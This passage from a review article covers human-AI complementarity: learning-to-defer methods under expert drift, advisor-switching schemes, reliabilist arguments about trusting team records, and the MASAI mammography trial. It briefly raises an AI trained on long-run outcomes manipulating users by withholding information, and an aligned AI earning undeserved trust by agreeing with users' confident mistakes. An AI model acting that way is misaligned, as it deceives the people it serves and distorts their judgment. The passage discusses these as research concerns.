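People also need a reason to keep checking. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) cites a result by Bastani and Cachon that paying people for accuracy becomes prohibitively expensive as the AI improves. If a worker earns 10p for each correct answer and the AI is right 98% of the time, a worker who accepts every answer earns an average of 9.8p per case, and even perfect checking would add only 0.2p. Employers can mix in cases whose answers they already know and reward people for catching the AI's errors on them.

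Training the AI on independent answers would stop it from converging on its users' decisions, so the AI that started at 96% would no longer decline. This wouldn't guarantee complementarity, because doctors who overruled the AI too often would still make the team worse than the AI alone. But doctors who know something that isn't in the scan could continue to improve the AI's answers, provided they also learned when to accept them.

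## Deferral rules that adapt to change

People often misjudge when to accept an AI's answer. An organisation can remove that choice through deferral, as in *Human-AI Complementarity*, where raters judged only the sentences on which the AI had low confidence. But a rule based only on the AI's confidence doesn't adjust when the person's accuracy changes, which can happen within a day.

Learning to defer is a machine-learning approach that accounts for the person's accuracy as well as the AI's confidence. A classifier predicts the answer, and a rejector decides whether to use that prediction or pass the case to a human expert.

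### The optimal rule and how it goes out of date

The system makes the fewest errors if the rejector defers a case with features x whenever

P(expert is right | x) ≥ P(classifier is right | x).

Developers estimate both probabilities from past cases for which they have the true answer and the expert's. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) do this by adding "defer" to the classifier's list of possible answers. Training rewards the model for giving a high probability to the true answer and, when the expert was right, to "defer" as well. If the classifier is right with probability c and the expert with probability e, an ideally trained model gives its best answer a score of c/(1 + e) and "defer" a score of e/(1 + e). The model picks the option with the higher score, so it defers when e is at least as large as c.

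The trained model contains a fixed estimate of e for each kind of case. Suppose the classifier has a 78% chance of being right on each case, while the expert is right 83% of the time early in the day and 72% of the time later. Half of the cases fall in each period.

| Who decides | Early | Late | Whole day | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 78% | 78% | 78% | |
| Expert alone | 83% | 72% | 77.5% | |
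| Rule trained on early cases only | 83% | 72% | 77.5% | −0.5 |
| Rule trained on all cases, ignoring the time | 78% | 78% | 78% | 0 |
| Rule that follows the expert's current accuracy | 83% | 78% | 80.5% | +2.5 |

The rule trained on early cases always defers to the expert. The rule trained on the whole day never defers, because the expert's average accuracy of 77.5% is just below the classifier's 78%. Only a rule that changes its decision during the day achieves complementarity. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) points out that such a rule helps only if the expert's accuracy crosses the classifier's. If the expert's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, the system should defer all day, and tracking the decline would not improve accuracy.

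The classifier's accuracy can change too. If a new scanner lowers it to 65% but the classifier still reports 78% confidence, a rule that tracks the expert's accuracy perfectly will assign the classifier cases that a tired expert would get right 72% of the time. This lowers the chance of a correct answer in each of those cases by 7 percentage points.

### Tracking a tiring expert

Expert drift is a change over time in how often a human expert is right. Mou and colleagues cite as evidence a workshop study by Alshabibi and colleagues in which 197 radiologists read mammograms. Specificity, the share of healthy cases that readers correctly clear, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. But specificity is only one part of accuracy, and a reader who becomes more willing to call a scan suspicious will clear fewer healthy cases but may also catch more cancers.

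Mou and colleagues let the expert's probability of being right depend on a case's position in a session. The best rule is then to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to be right. The simpler of their two versions learns a separate "defer" score for each position, so it can learn that an expert usually does badly on, say, the fortieth image. The other uses a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one case to the next. The network receives each new case along with the expert's most recent known result, right or wrong. That result stays the same when the classifier handles a case.

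They compared both versions with standard deferral, trained on the same kind of data but without information about time. In all three tasks, they simulated an expert who had a set chance of being right at each step, regardless of how hard the case was.

The first task was to name the object in a small photograph, in sessions of 50 images. The simulated experts followed the accuracy of three real crowdworkers. One worker's accuracy was almost perfect for the first 120 of 200 images and then collapsed, another's dipped briefly, and the third's declined late in the session before partly recovering. The second task was to identify 14 findings in chest X-rays, with an expert who tired over each working day and recovered less towards the end of the week. The third was to sort tweets into hate speech, merely offensive language and neither, in sequences of ten. For this task, the researchers invented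 three patterns of accuracy: a steady decline from 100% to 55%, a warm-up followed by fatigue, and improvement with practice.

The table shows accuracy, except for the X-rays, where it shows the area under the ROC curve.

| Task and expert | Standard deferral | Separate score per step | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, late collapse | 90.4% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| Photographs, brief lapse | 91.5% | 93.5% | 93.7% |
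| Photographs, late decline | 93.9% | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| X-rays, general radiology | 0.792 | 0.837 | 0.836 |
| X-rays, emergency department | 0.774 | 0.807 | 0.806 |
| Tweets, steady decline | 90.7% | 91.6% | 92.1% |
| Tweets, warm-up then fatigue | 91.1% | 92.4% | 92.5% |
| Tweets, practice | 93.0% | 93.4% | 93.9% |

Both versions beat standard deferral every time, and on the photographs they also beat the classifier alone and the expert alone. On the tweets, the classifier alone was right about 88% of the time, and by the researchers' formulas, no simulated expert averaged more than that. Standard deferral was thus already roughly 3 to 5 points more accurate than the better of the two, and the recurrent network added about 1 point more. A rule that ignores drift can still achieve complementarity if the classifier's confidence indicates which cases it is likely to get wrong.

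The drift in these tests was much stronger than usual. Only 18 of the 2,571 crowdworkers in the photograph dataset lost more than 10 points of accuracy between the first and second halves of their session. Mou and colleagues chose their three from those 18, and the one whose accuracy collapsed had failed the dataset's attention checks. For the X-rays, they took the fatigue pattern from a study of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists, and the range of accuracy (69.5% to 88.5%) from a separate comparison of three radiologists. Drift within that range was too small to change who should decide, so they amplified it until the expert's accuracy ranged from about 50% to 100%. The X-ray results show that the method can follow a very unreliable expert, but they give little reason to expect a benefit with ordinary radiologists.

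Simulating the expert also makes complementarity easier to achieve, because the simulated expert was as good on hard images as on easy ones, while a real person tends to struggle with some of the same images as the classifier. To check whether this mattered, Mou and colleagues replayed the three crowdworkers' actual answers. The recurrent network beat standard deferral by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, close to the gains with simulated experts, though the 0.8-point gain could easily be due to chance.

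However, they trained each system on one person's accuracy curve, drawn from the same 200 answers they used to test it, so the system had in effect learned in advance when that person would lose concentration. It would be fairer to train the system on a person's earlier sessions and test it on a later one, since people may not tire at the same point every time.

### Unexpected drift and poor feedback

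Most of the gain came from the learned timetable. When Mou and colleagues gave the recurrent network no feedback about the expert during the photograph tests, its accuracy fell by at most 0.36 points and it still beat standard deferral by 0.9 to 3.0 points. Because feedback added so little, imperfect feedback could do little damage. For the crowdworker whose accuracy collapsed, feedback added 0.36 points when it arrived immediately, 0.27 when 30% of it was wrong, 0.25 when the system received only a quarter of it, and 0.15 when it arrived only every ten images. For the other two, it added less than 0.05 points in every condition.

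Feedback should matter more when an expert departs from the usual pattern. The researchers tested this by lowering the simulated expert's accuracy by 15 points for five images, without retraining the systems. The table gives the advantage over standard deferral on those images, in percentage points.

| Expert | Separate scores, no drop | Separate scores, 15-point drop | Recurrent network, no drop | Recurrent network, 15-point drop |
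|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late collapse | 3.44 | 2.80 | 3.33 | 2.43 |
| Brief lapse | 2.01 | 1.38 | 2.15 | 0.74 |
| Late decline | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.15 |

Feedback improved the recurrent network's results by 0.58, 0.39 and 0.20 points during the drop, more than in normal conditions. Yet the simpler version, which uses only each image's position and receives no feedback, did as well or better. It also performed better when the researchers extended the sessions from 50 images to 60. By reusing its last "defer" score, it stayed ahead of standard deferral in every test, while the recurrent network fell as much as 1.6 points behind when the expert who declined late became another 10 points less accurate. So the experiments support scheduling work around known patterns of fatigue more strongly than detecting fatigue as it happens.

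### What other methods allow to change

Mou and colleagues assume that the cases keep coming from the same source and that the right answer to each stays the same. Other methods relax different assumptions.

When a hospital replaces the radiologist on duty, a system trained on the previous one may defer the wrong cases. In *Learning to Defer to a Population*, Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024) train the rejector, which decides when to defer, on many experts so it can adapt to a new one using a few cases that person has already answered. One version gives the most weight to answered cases that resemble the current one. It could learn, for example, that a new radiologist is good at fractures but weaker on lung disease.

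The same approach might treat a tired radiologist as a new expert, but a small set of answers gives little information about small changes in accuracy. With 20 answers from someone who is right 83% of the time, the standard error is about 8 points, so the system could hardly distinguish 83% from 72%. What it has learned about other experts would help only if they are similar to the tired radiologist. Tailor and colleagues assume that new experts come from the same unchanging population as the experts in the training data.

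*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) presents a deferral system that allows both the set of available experts and their accuracy to change during use. The system learns only whether the option it chose was right. It usually takes the highest-scoring option, but sometimes it picks at random among all possible answers and available experts to find out how they perform. Under certain conditions, its average loss per case approaches that of the best fixed rule chosen with hindsight.

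They tested the method on 100,000 news articles in four categories, with three artificial experts who each knew two categories and guessed on the other two. As the experts' knowledge moved to different categories, the system kept choosing experts who were usually right, and its overall accuracy rose.

In one of their schedules, the chance that the system chooses at random falls to 10% by the thousandth case and 1% by the millionth. This makes sense if there is less and less to discover, but if experts keep changing, a system that has run for years may be slow to detect these changes. Random choices can also be unacceptable. A hospital might occasionally send a scan to a different radiologist, but it couldn't give a patient a random diagnosis.

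A system can avoid random choices if it can infer something about the other experts from one expert's performance. Montreuil, Yu and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to forecasting in *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models*. They fit a statistical model to an archive of every available expert's past forecasts and the true values. The model separates what the experts have in common from what is particular to each, and allows these relations to change between hidden regimes, such as ordinary and unusual demand.

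In use, the system pays for at most one expert's forecast at a time, but updates its beliefs about all of them. If expert A's forecast turns out higher than predicted, the expected forecast of expert B changes by

(covariance of A and B / variance of A) × (A's forecast − predicted forecast).

Within one regime, hearing from expert A reduces the variance in what the system expects from expert B by the square of their correlation, so a correlation of 0.8 removes 64% of it. On three datasets, the method's costs were 1.2%, 9.6% and 1.7% lower than those of the best of eight alternatives. But the experts were regression models, and the system learned the true value after every forecast. Radiologists may tire together on a busy shift, so one radiologist's errors could help predict their colleagues' errors, but a hospital can't expect to learn the true diagnosis before the next scan.

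*Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* is about choosing actions, such as what interest rate to offer on a small loan. Past records show the profit only at the rate the lender actually offered. The method can train the AI together with the rule that divides the work between the AI and people, so the AI concentrates on decisions where people do worse. It handles covariate shift with the detector mentioned earlier, which sends unfamiliar cases to people.

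| Method | What may change | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Mou and colleagues | One expert's accuracy over time | The cases and their right answers stay the same |
| Tailor and colleagues | Which expert is available | New experts resemble those in training |
| Dang and colleagues | The cases, the available experts and their accuracy | The recorded information relates to the right answer in a fixed way |
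| Montreuil and colleagues | The quantity to forecast, the experts and how they relate | The true value arrives after every forecast |
| *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* | The mix of cases | People do better than the AI on unfamiliar cases |

A hospital may need several of these methods at once. If it buys a new scanner the same week a new radiologist starts, the system has to estimate how accurately both the AI and the radiologist read the new images. The radiologist's correct answers on old images from another hospital would not be enough to decide which of them should read the new ones.

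### Switching between two kinds of advice

Many organisations can't let an AI make the final decision, so they can't use these rules as they stand. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) presents a method that instead chooses which of two AIs advises the person. An aligned AI imitates the person's judgment on cases where the person feels confident. A complementary AI is designed to be right on cases where the person feels unsure.

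The method depends on a model of trust. When people are confident, they ignore the AI's advice. When they are unsure, they follow it with probability

r = 1 − share of confident cases where the AI disagrees with them.

Suppose someone is confident about 70% of cases and right on 90% of those, but right on only 60% of the cases where they are unsure. A complementary AI is right on 85% of the unsure cases. If it disagrees with them on a fifth of the confident cases, they follow it on only 80% of the unsure ones, so their accuracy is 80% on those cases and 87% overall. If an aligned AI handles the confident cases instead and always agrees with them, they follow the complementary AI every time they are unsure, and their overall accuracy rises to 88.5%.

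Amin and colleagues report that the method made teams up to 9% more accurate than an AI trained only for its own accuracy did, and up to 6% more accurate than a single AI trained for team performance did. They tested it in simulations and on a benchmark built from data on people's accuracy and confidence. These tests assume that people respond to agreement as modeled.

Real users might respond differently over time. An AI that agrees with someone's confident mistakes gains undeserved trust, and may lose some of it once the person discovers those mistakes. Users would also find it harder to learn the error boundary, because their advice comes from two AIs that fail on different cases. And as people gain or lose skill, the cases they feel confident about change, so developers would have to keep updating how the system chooses between the two AIs.

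### Outcomes the system never sees

A deferral system can learn whether an expert is right only on the cases it sends to that expert. If it stops deferring because the expert is tired, it receives no further evidence and can't detect when the expert has recovered. Mou and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest deferring some cases just to gather feedback.

Such feedback can be slow to collect. Suppose the classifier is still right 78% of the time, and the system puts the odds at 19 to 1 that the expert is right 72% of the time rather than 83%. If the expert has recovered to 83%, the system needs on average about 94 known outcomes from the expert's cases before it estimates that deferring is the better choice. If it sends one case in 20 to the expert, that takes nearly 1,900 cases. Detecting the original decline, starting from equally strong confidence that the expert was at 83%,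 would have taken about 74 outcomes, but these would have come faster because the expert was deciding every case.

This helps explain why the learned timetable contributed more than feedback in the photograph experiments. A system that has learned that the expert usually recovers overnight can start deferring again in the morning without waiting for evidence. It will still miss recoveries and declines that follow no regular pattern.

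The outcomes a deferral system records may misrepresent the expert's ability. The system mostly defers cases that are hard for the classifier, and many of those are probably hard for people too. If it starts to defer only the hardest cases, the expert's score will fall even if the expert is as able as before. The system could wrongly attribute the drop to fatigue and defer even less. It should therefore compare the expert's results with those expected on cases of the same difficulty.

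The system also gets no new data on skills the expert no longer uses. An expert who stops handling routine cases may get worse at them, but the system would keep its old estimate of their skill and might hand those cases back if the AI begins to fail on them. Sending the expert an occasional routine case would reveal the decline, and regular practice on such cases might prevent it.

These checks take expert time, which is usually scarce. Heydari simulates how to allocate human review when that time is limited. An organisation that can't defer every case on which the expert is better should defer those where the expert's advantage is largest, which may not be the ones where the AI is least confident. For example, the AI might be right 55% of the time on one kind of case and 75% on another, while a rested expert is right 60% and 90% of the time. Deferring the first kind then gains 5 percentage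 points and the second 15. If fatigue lowers the expert's accuracy to 58% and 77%, the gains fall to 3 and 2 points, and it becomes better to defer the first kind.

Deferring a case can also add to the expert's fatigue. Mou and colleagues describe a method by Zhang and colleagues (2026) that models how an expert's accuracy changes with the work done so far and limits how many cases the system may defer. With such a model, a hospital might choose not to defer a morning case where deferral would gain only 1 point, so that its radiologist is still alert for an afternoon case where it would gain 15.

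## Whether past complementarity is evidence of future complementarity

A deferral rule divides the work according to how well the person and the AI have done so far. A hospital that keeps using an AI because a trial found that it helped is also relying on past performance. Since nobody can check for complementarity at the moment of a decision, the hospital needs a reason to think that the trial's result still applies.

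### From a good record to a justified belief

Ferrario and colleagues base their account on reliabilism, a philosophical theory. In Alvin Goldman's version, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Someone who reads the temperature off a good thermometer is justified in believing it, even if they don't know how thermometers work. Computational reliabilism extends this to computers, so that people may accept the output of a program or an AI if the process behind it usually gives good enough answers to questions of that kind.

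Their argument starts from the premise that a person and an AI who work together in a set way form one such process. A patient is then justified in accepting the team's diagnosis if and only if the process is reliable for that kind of diagnosis. Reliability concerns how the process would perform across all the cases it might be used on. Nobody can observe this directly, so we have to infer it from indicators, and the last premise is that a record of complementarity is one of them. The record therefore gives the patient some reason to accept the next diagnosis.

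Ferrario and colleagues group a record of complementarity with other measures of performance, such as how often people catch the AI's errors. Their other indicators concern either scientific standards, such as whether anyone has validated the process on outside data, or the institution, including its training, audits and who is accountable for mistakes.

On this account, complementarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. Someone who always follows a perfect AI gives reliable answers without ever outperforming it. In another example, a forensic examiner compares voices with the help of a speaker-recognition tool. She and the tool usually agree, so together they do only slightly better than the better of the two would alone. Her lab's findings are still reliable because the lab uses the tool only on suitable recordings and has colleagues review the work.

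It is less clear what a record of complementarity adds to a record of accuracy. If a team's diagnoses are right 92% of the time, a patient has equally good reason to believe them whether the AI alone would be right 88% or 95% of the time. Ferrario and colleagues answer that complementarity supports the claim that the process would have been less reliable if the person or the AI had acted alone. That matters a great deal to a hospital deciding whether to keep both, but less to a patient who only has to decide whether to believe the team.

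### Whether it is still the same process

A record of past complementarity supports a prediction only if the process that produced it will also make the next decision. Ferrario and colleagues treat a process as the same if the task, the AI and the way of consulting it stay the same, even when different qualified people take part. Replacing one trained radiologist with another therefore continues the old process, but installing a new version of the AI starts a new one with no record.

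The rule about staff is safe only if "qualified" includes knowing where the AI fails. An equally skilled newcomer who follows the AI on every case will do no better than the AI alone.

The rule about updates seems too strict if it means that a small repair makes years of evidence worthless. But under a looser rule, a hospital could describe its process as "using whichever version is current", and its record would then seem to cover versions that nobody has tested. Philosophers call this the generality problem. Any answer is the product of many types of process, some narrow and some broad, and these can differ in reliability.

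An update can change how an AI performs. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of Transpara, a commercial AI that scores each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk, on 117,709 old breast-cancer screening examinations from Norway. The newer version was better overall, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.928, compared with 0.908 for the older one.

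| Cancers | Number | Scored 10 by old version | Scored 10 by new version | Scored 10 by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by radiologists at screening | 737 | 642 | 689 | 631 |
| Diagnosed later, before the next screening | 200 | 90 | 89 | 66 |

The second row matters most for complementarity, because it covers cancers that two radiologists working without AI did not find at screening. After the update, almost the same number of these cancers got the highest score, but about a quarter of them were different cancers. A hospital that had measured how well the old version made up for its radiologists' oversights would have to repeat the measurement with the new version. The scores don't show how many of these cancers the radiologists would have found with the AI's help, and some may not have been visible at screening.

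Ferrario and colleagues respond to worries about change by treating stability as part of reliability. If updates, shifts in the data or human learning make the team's results unstable, there is less reason to call the process reliable. They regard complementarity as strong evidence only if the gain is large enough to matter, has been stable over time and through foreseeable changes, and doesn't overburden the people involved.

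This is a reasonable reply, but it concedes most of the objection. A single successful test is weak evidence of stability, and even ten thousand cases with one version provide no experience of an update. The evidence that complementarity will survive an update therefore has to come mainly from earlier updates that it survived.

Few teams will have enough of this experience. Suppose each update has the same independent chance of ending complementarity. Even if that chance were 50%, one team in 16 would keep its advantage through four updates. A team would have to keep its advantage through 29 updates to rule out a 10% risk per update at the usual 5% significance level.

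Knowing why the team does well can make up for a short record. Ferrario and colleagues describe Jack, a mathematics student who uses a free language model for his exercises. He makes it show its intermediate steps and checks them against his textbook and lecture notes. His classmate Lloyd has some reason to trust the answers because Jack's method has worked before. The supplier could replace a free model at any time, but Jack's checks would catch many of a new model's mistakes too. If Jack had succeeded by remembering which topics the old model got wrong, Lloyd would have much less reason to trust him after an update.

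### What an organisation should report

Ferrario and colleagues propose a checklist of 14 items for organisations to document. Five of the items directly concern whether an old result still applies.

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Scope | Which cases the AI is for, and what should lead staff to stop using it or refer the case |
| Way of working | How people consult the AI, and what happens when they disagree with it |
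| Users' competence | Who may use the AI, how often they train, and which of its known failures the training covers |
| Performance | The errors of the human, the AI and the team, with the size and stability of the complementarity gap |
| Updates and drift | Which version is in use, what triggers a new evaluation, and how staff hear about changes |

Such a record would let an outsider see that the supplier had replaced the AI since the last evaluation. The organisation still has to decide how often to repeat the measurements and how large a change should count.

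The checklist also includes the cost of working together. Ferrario and colleagues subtract this cost from the complementarity gap:

net gain = gap − λ × cost.

The threshold λ is the smallest improvement that the organisation would accept for each unit of cost. In the two-region illustration, the human decides 200 of every 1,000 cases, which takes 50 hours at 15 minutes each. The gap of 4 points means 40 fewer errors than the AI alone would make. If the organisation wants to avoid at least one error for every two hours of work, λ is 0.5 and the net gain is 40 − 0.5 × 50 = 15 errors. Suppose an update then makes the AI right on 70% of unusual cases instead of 60%. The gap falls to 2 points, or 20 errors, and the net gain falls to −5. There is still complementarity after the update, but too little to justify the 50 hours of human work.

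Ferrario and colleagues advise regulators not to make complementarity a legal requirement, because organisations would concentrate on passing a yes-or-no test. A hospital could pass by buying a weaker AI that its doctors find easier to beat.

### Comparing with the right alternative

Even accurate records can mislead an organisation if it compares the team with the wrong alternative. Heydari distinguishes three comparisons. To test for complementarity, an organisation compares the team with the better of its members now. It may instead want to compare its present workflow with another it could use now, such as two people deciding without an AI. Or it may want to compare policies over time, with each policy starting from the same point and producing its own history of practice and learning.

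The table gives the full figures for his example of a team that gets worse while its advantage over the human grows. The last two rows add an invented group of people who started at the same level, never used the AI and improved slightly through practice.

| | At the start | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Team | 90 | 85 |
| Human without the AI | 80 | 70 |
| AI alone | 75 | 75 |
| Team's advantage over the human | +10 | +15 |
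| Complementarity gap | +10 | +10 |
| People who never used the AI | 80 | 82 |
| Team's advantage over them | +10 | +3 |

The change in any gap is the change in the team's score minus the change in the score it is compared with. Here the team loses 5 points and the human loses 10, so the team's advantage over the human grows by 5. The complementarity gap, which compares the team with its better member, doesn't grow, because the AI is now the better member and its score of 75 keeps the benchmark from falling further.

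That protection depends on the AI being good enough. If the AI alone scored 60, the human would still be the better member, and the complementarity gap would also rise from 10 to 15 even though the team got worse. An organisation should therefore report the team's score alongside any gap.

The comparison with people who never used the AI can lead to a different decision. With its current staff, the organisation should keep the AI, because removing it would lower performance from 85 to 70. But it may have been wrong to introduce the AI in this way. If both trends continued at the same rate, the team would score 80 and then 75, while people without the AI would score 84 and then 86. The team's total score would be higher after three periods but lower after four. Heydari's formula also gives later periods less weight and subtracts the cost of switching arrangements.

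Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, also argue for judging whole histories of interaction. They describe a programmer who relies on a coding assistant, becomes cautious after it makes mistakes, and goes back to checking its work less once it has done well for a while. The answer users prefer at one moment may encourage over-reliance later. An assistant that admits uncertainty may be less popular at first but lead to better code. They would therefore train and evaluate an AI on the overall result of many steps.

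They define complementarity separately at each step, as the person and the AI achieving more together than either would alone, given everything that has happened between them so far. This makes the role of history explicit, but the person in the comparison has still been using the AI. If that use has weakened the person's skills, complementarity becomes easier to achieve, as in the example above with a weak AI. Comparing the total over the whole series with the total under another policy would reveal the decline.

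Chen and colleagues discuss the objection that single evaluations are easier to repeat and to run on a large scale. They accept this and want to add evaluations of whole histories while keeping the single ones. Another objection is that an AI rewarded for long-run results might learn to manipulate its users, for instance by withholding information. This is a serious problem for training but much less of one for measurement, because a hospital can follow its teams for years without rewarding the AI.

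### What the MASAI trial establishes

The MASAI trial in Sweden is among the strongest field trials of AI-supported decisions. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its follow-up. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, the AI helped decide whether one or two radiologists would read each examination and helped them detect cancers.

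An early analysis of 80,033 women, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives later figures of 6.4 and 5.0. Finding more cancers doesn't prove that screening has improved, since some of them might never have caused harm. The main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a screening that didn't detect them and the next scheduled one.

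| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers decided in advance that AI-supported screening would pass if they could rule out a 20% increase in interval cancers. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the usual rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so it passed. The trial doesn't show that AI reduced interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1. Sensitivity rose significantly (p = 0.031).

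This is good evidence for Heydari's comparison between workflows. A health service with similar patients, staff and software has reason to prefer the AI-supported workflow, especially as it also takes much less of radiologists' time. But the evidence doesn't test complementarity, because no group was assessed by the AI alone.

The trial also can't show whether the radiologists' skills changed, because it randomly assigned women rather than radiologists. If the same radiologists read examinations from both groups, any skill they lost by using the AI would have lowered the results of both. The comparison between the groups could then look equally good, or better, while screening as a whole got worse. Researchers would need to randomly assign radiologists or clinics to find out.

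The MASAI follow-up also appeared more than a year after clinics could start using a newer version of the software. The trial used the older of the two Transpara versions that Larsen and colleagues compared, and the newer one became available in December 2024. Some delay is unavoidable, because interval cancers can take two years to emerge. Repeating the trial for every version isn't practical, since there were only about 175 interval cancers among more than 100,000 women.

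The result also may not hold in other places. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (2025), an earlier analysis of the trial, lists four screening sites, all in southwest Sweden. A hospital elsewhere could use the trial as a reason to try the AI, then check its own early results, such as how many women radiologists call back and how many of those women have cancer.

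### A study that would test persistence

A direct test would measure the performance of the human, the AI and the team several times, perhaps every three months and after every update. Each round would need new cases with confirmed answers, since people may remember old cases. Researchers would randomly assign some people to use the AI in their daily work and others to work without it for the whole study. In each round, the AI users would decide some cases with the AI and some without it.

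The researchers should also keep the first version of the AI and run it on every new set of cases. Unlike the people, that version doesn't change, so if its accuracy falls, the cases have changed. Without this check, the researchers could easily mistake harder cases for a loss of human skill.

Average scores aren't enough to tell which workflow is better. In one of Heydari's illustrations, two groups with different histories both reach an unaided accuracy of 68%, but one can correct more of the AI's failures, and this reverses which workflow is better. Researchers should therefore record which cases each member gets wrong. At the end of the study, they could give everyone the same AI under the same rules, so that any remaining difference between the groups would come from what they had done before.

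Heydari points out that taking a test without the AI gives people practice, which could prevent the loss of skill that the study is meant to detect. He suggests randomly varying how often people take such tests. The researchers would have to follow individuals as well as group averages.

The main obstacle is the number of cases. Suppose the team is right 91% of the time and the AI 88%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the study needs about 1,630 cases per arm in every wave. With three human arms (AI users with the AI, AI users without it, and people who never use it), that is about 4,890 decisions per wave, or 400 hours of work at five minutes each.

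The comparison needs fewer cases if the team and the AI judge the same ones. If exactly one of them is right on 9% of those cases, about 780 are enough. More cases are needed when each person judges many of them, because one person's results tend to be similar. If each person judges 40 cases and the correlation between results from the same person is 0.02, the number needed rises from 1,630 to about 2,900.

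Showing that complementarity has declined takes more cases than showing that it exists. A common mistake is to conclude that the gap has shrunk because it was significant in one wave and not in the next. Researchers have to test the change itself.

| What the study should detect | Cases per arm and wave |
|---|---|
| A gap of 3 points in one wave | 1,630 |
| A fall from 3 points to zero between two waves | 3,500 |
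| A fall from 3 points to 1.5 between two waves | 13,500 |

These figures assume separate cases for each arm and don't account for the correlation between answers from the same person. Few hospitals could detect on their own that the gap had halved, but several that use the same AI could pool their results.

An employer may also be unwilling to keep an AI from some of its staff for years. It could instead introduce the AI one department at a time, in random order, so that departments still waiting serve as the group that has never used it. That comparison ends when the last department gets the AI, so the rollout would have to be slow enough for skills to change before then.

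In September 2025, Chen and colleagues held a workshop with 70 people from 43 institutions. The participants named the scarcity of longitudinal studies as a major obstacle and noted that private companies own much of the data on real use. Several existing studies nevertheless include parts of the design.

| Study | What it provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| *Human-AI Complementarity* | Accuracy of human, AI and team as raters gained practice | Fresh cases, and tracking of individual raters |
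| Pedersen and colleagues | The same doctors before, during and after using an AI | Similar doctors who never used it |
| Bastani and colleagues | Random assignment, with students who never had the chatbot | A comparison with the AI alone, and a longer follow-up |
| MASAI | A very large randomised comparison of two workflows | Separate results for the AI and for single radiologists, repeated over time |

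Some of these gaps would be easy to fill. The researchers in the fact-checking study could have given each rater an anonymous code and added a few hundred new sentences to every wave. Researchers running a screening trial could save the AI's scores and each radiologist's first judgment, then run any later version of the AI on the same images. Within days, they could find out which cancers the new version had started to miss, though they would still need new readings to learn how radiologists respond to it.
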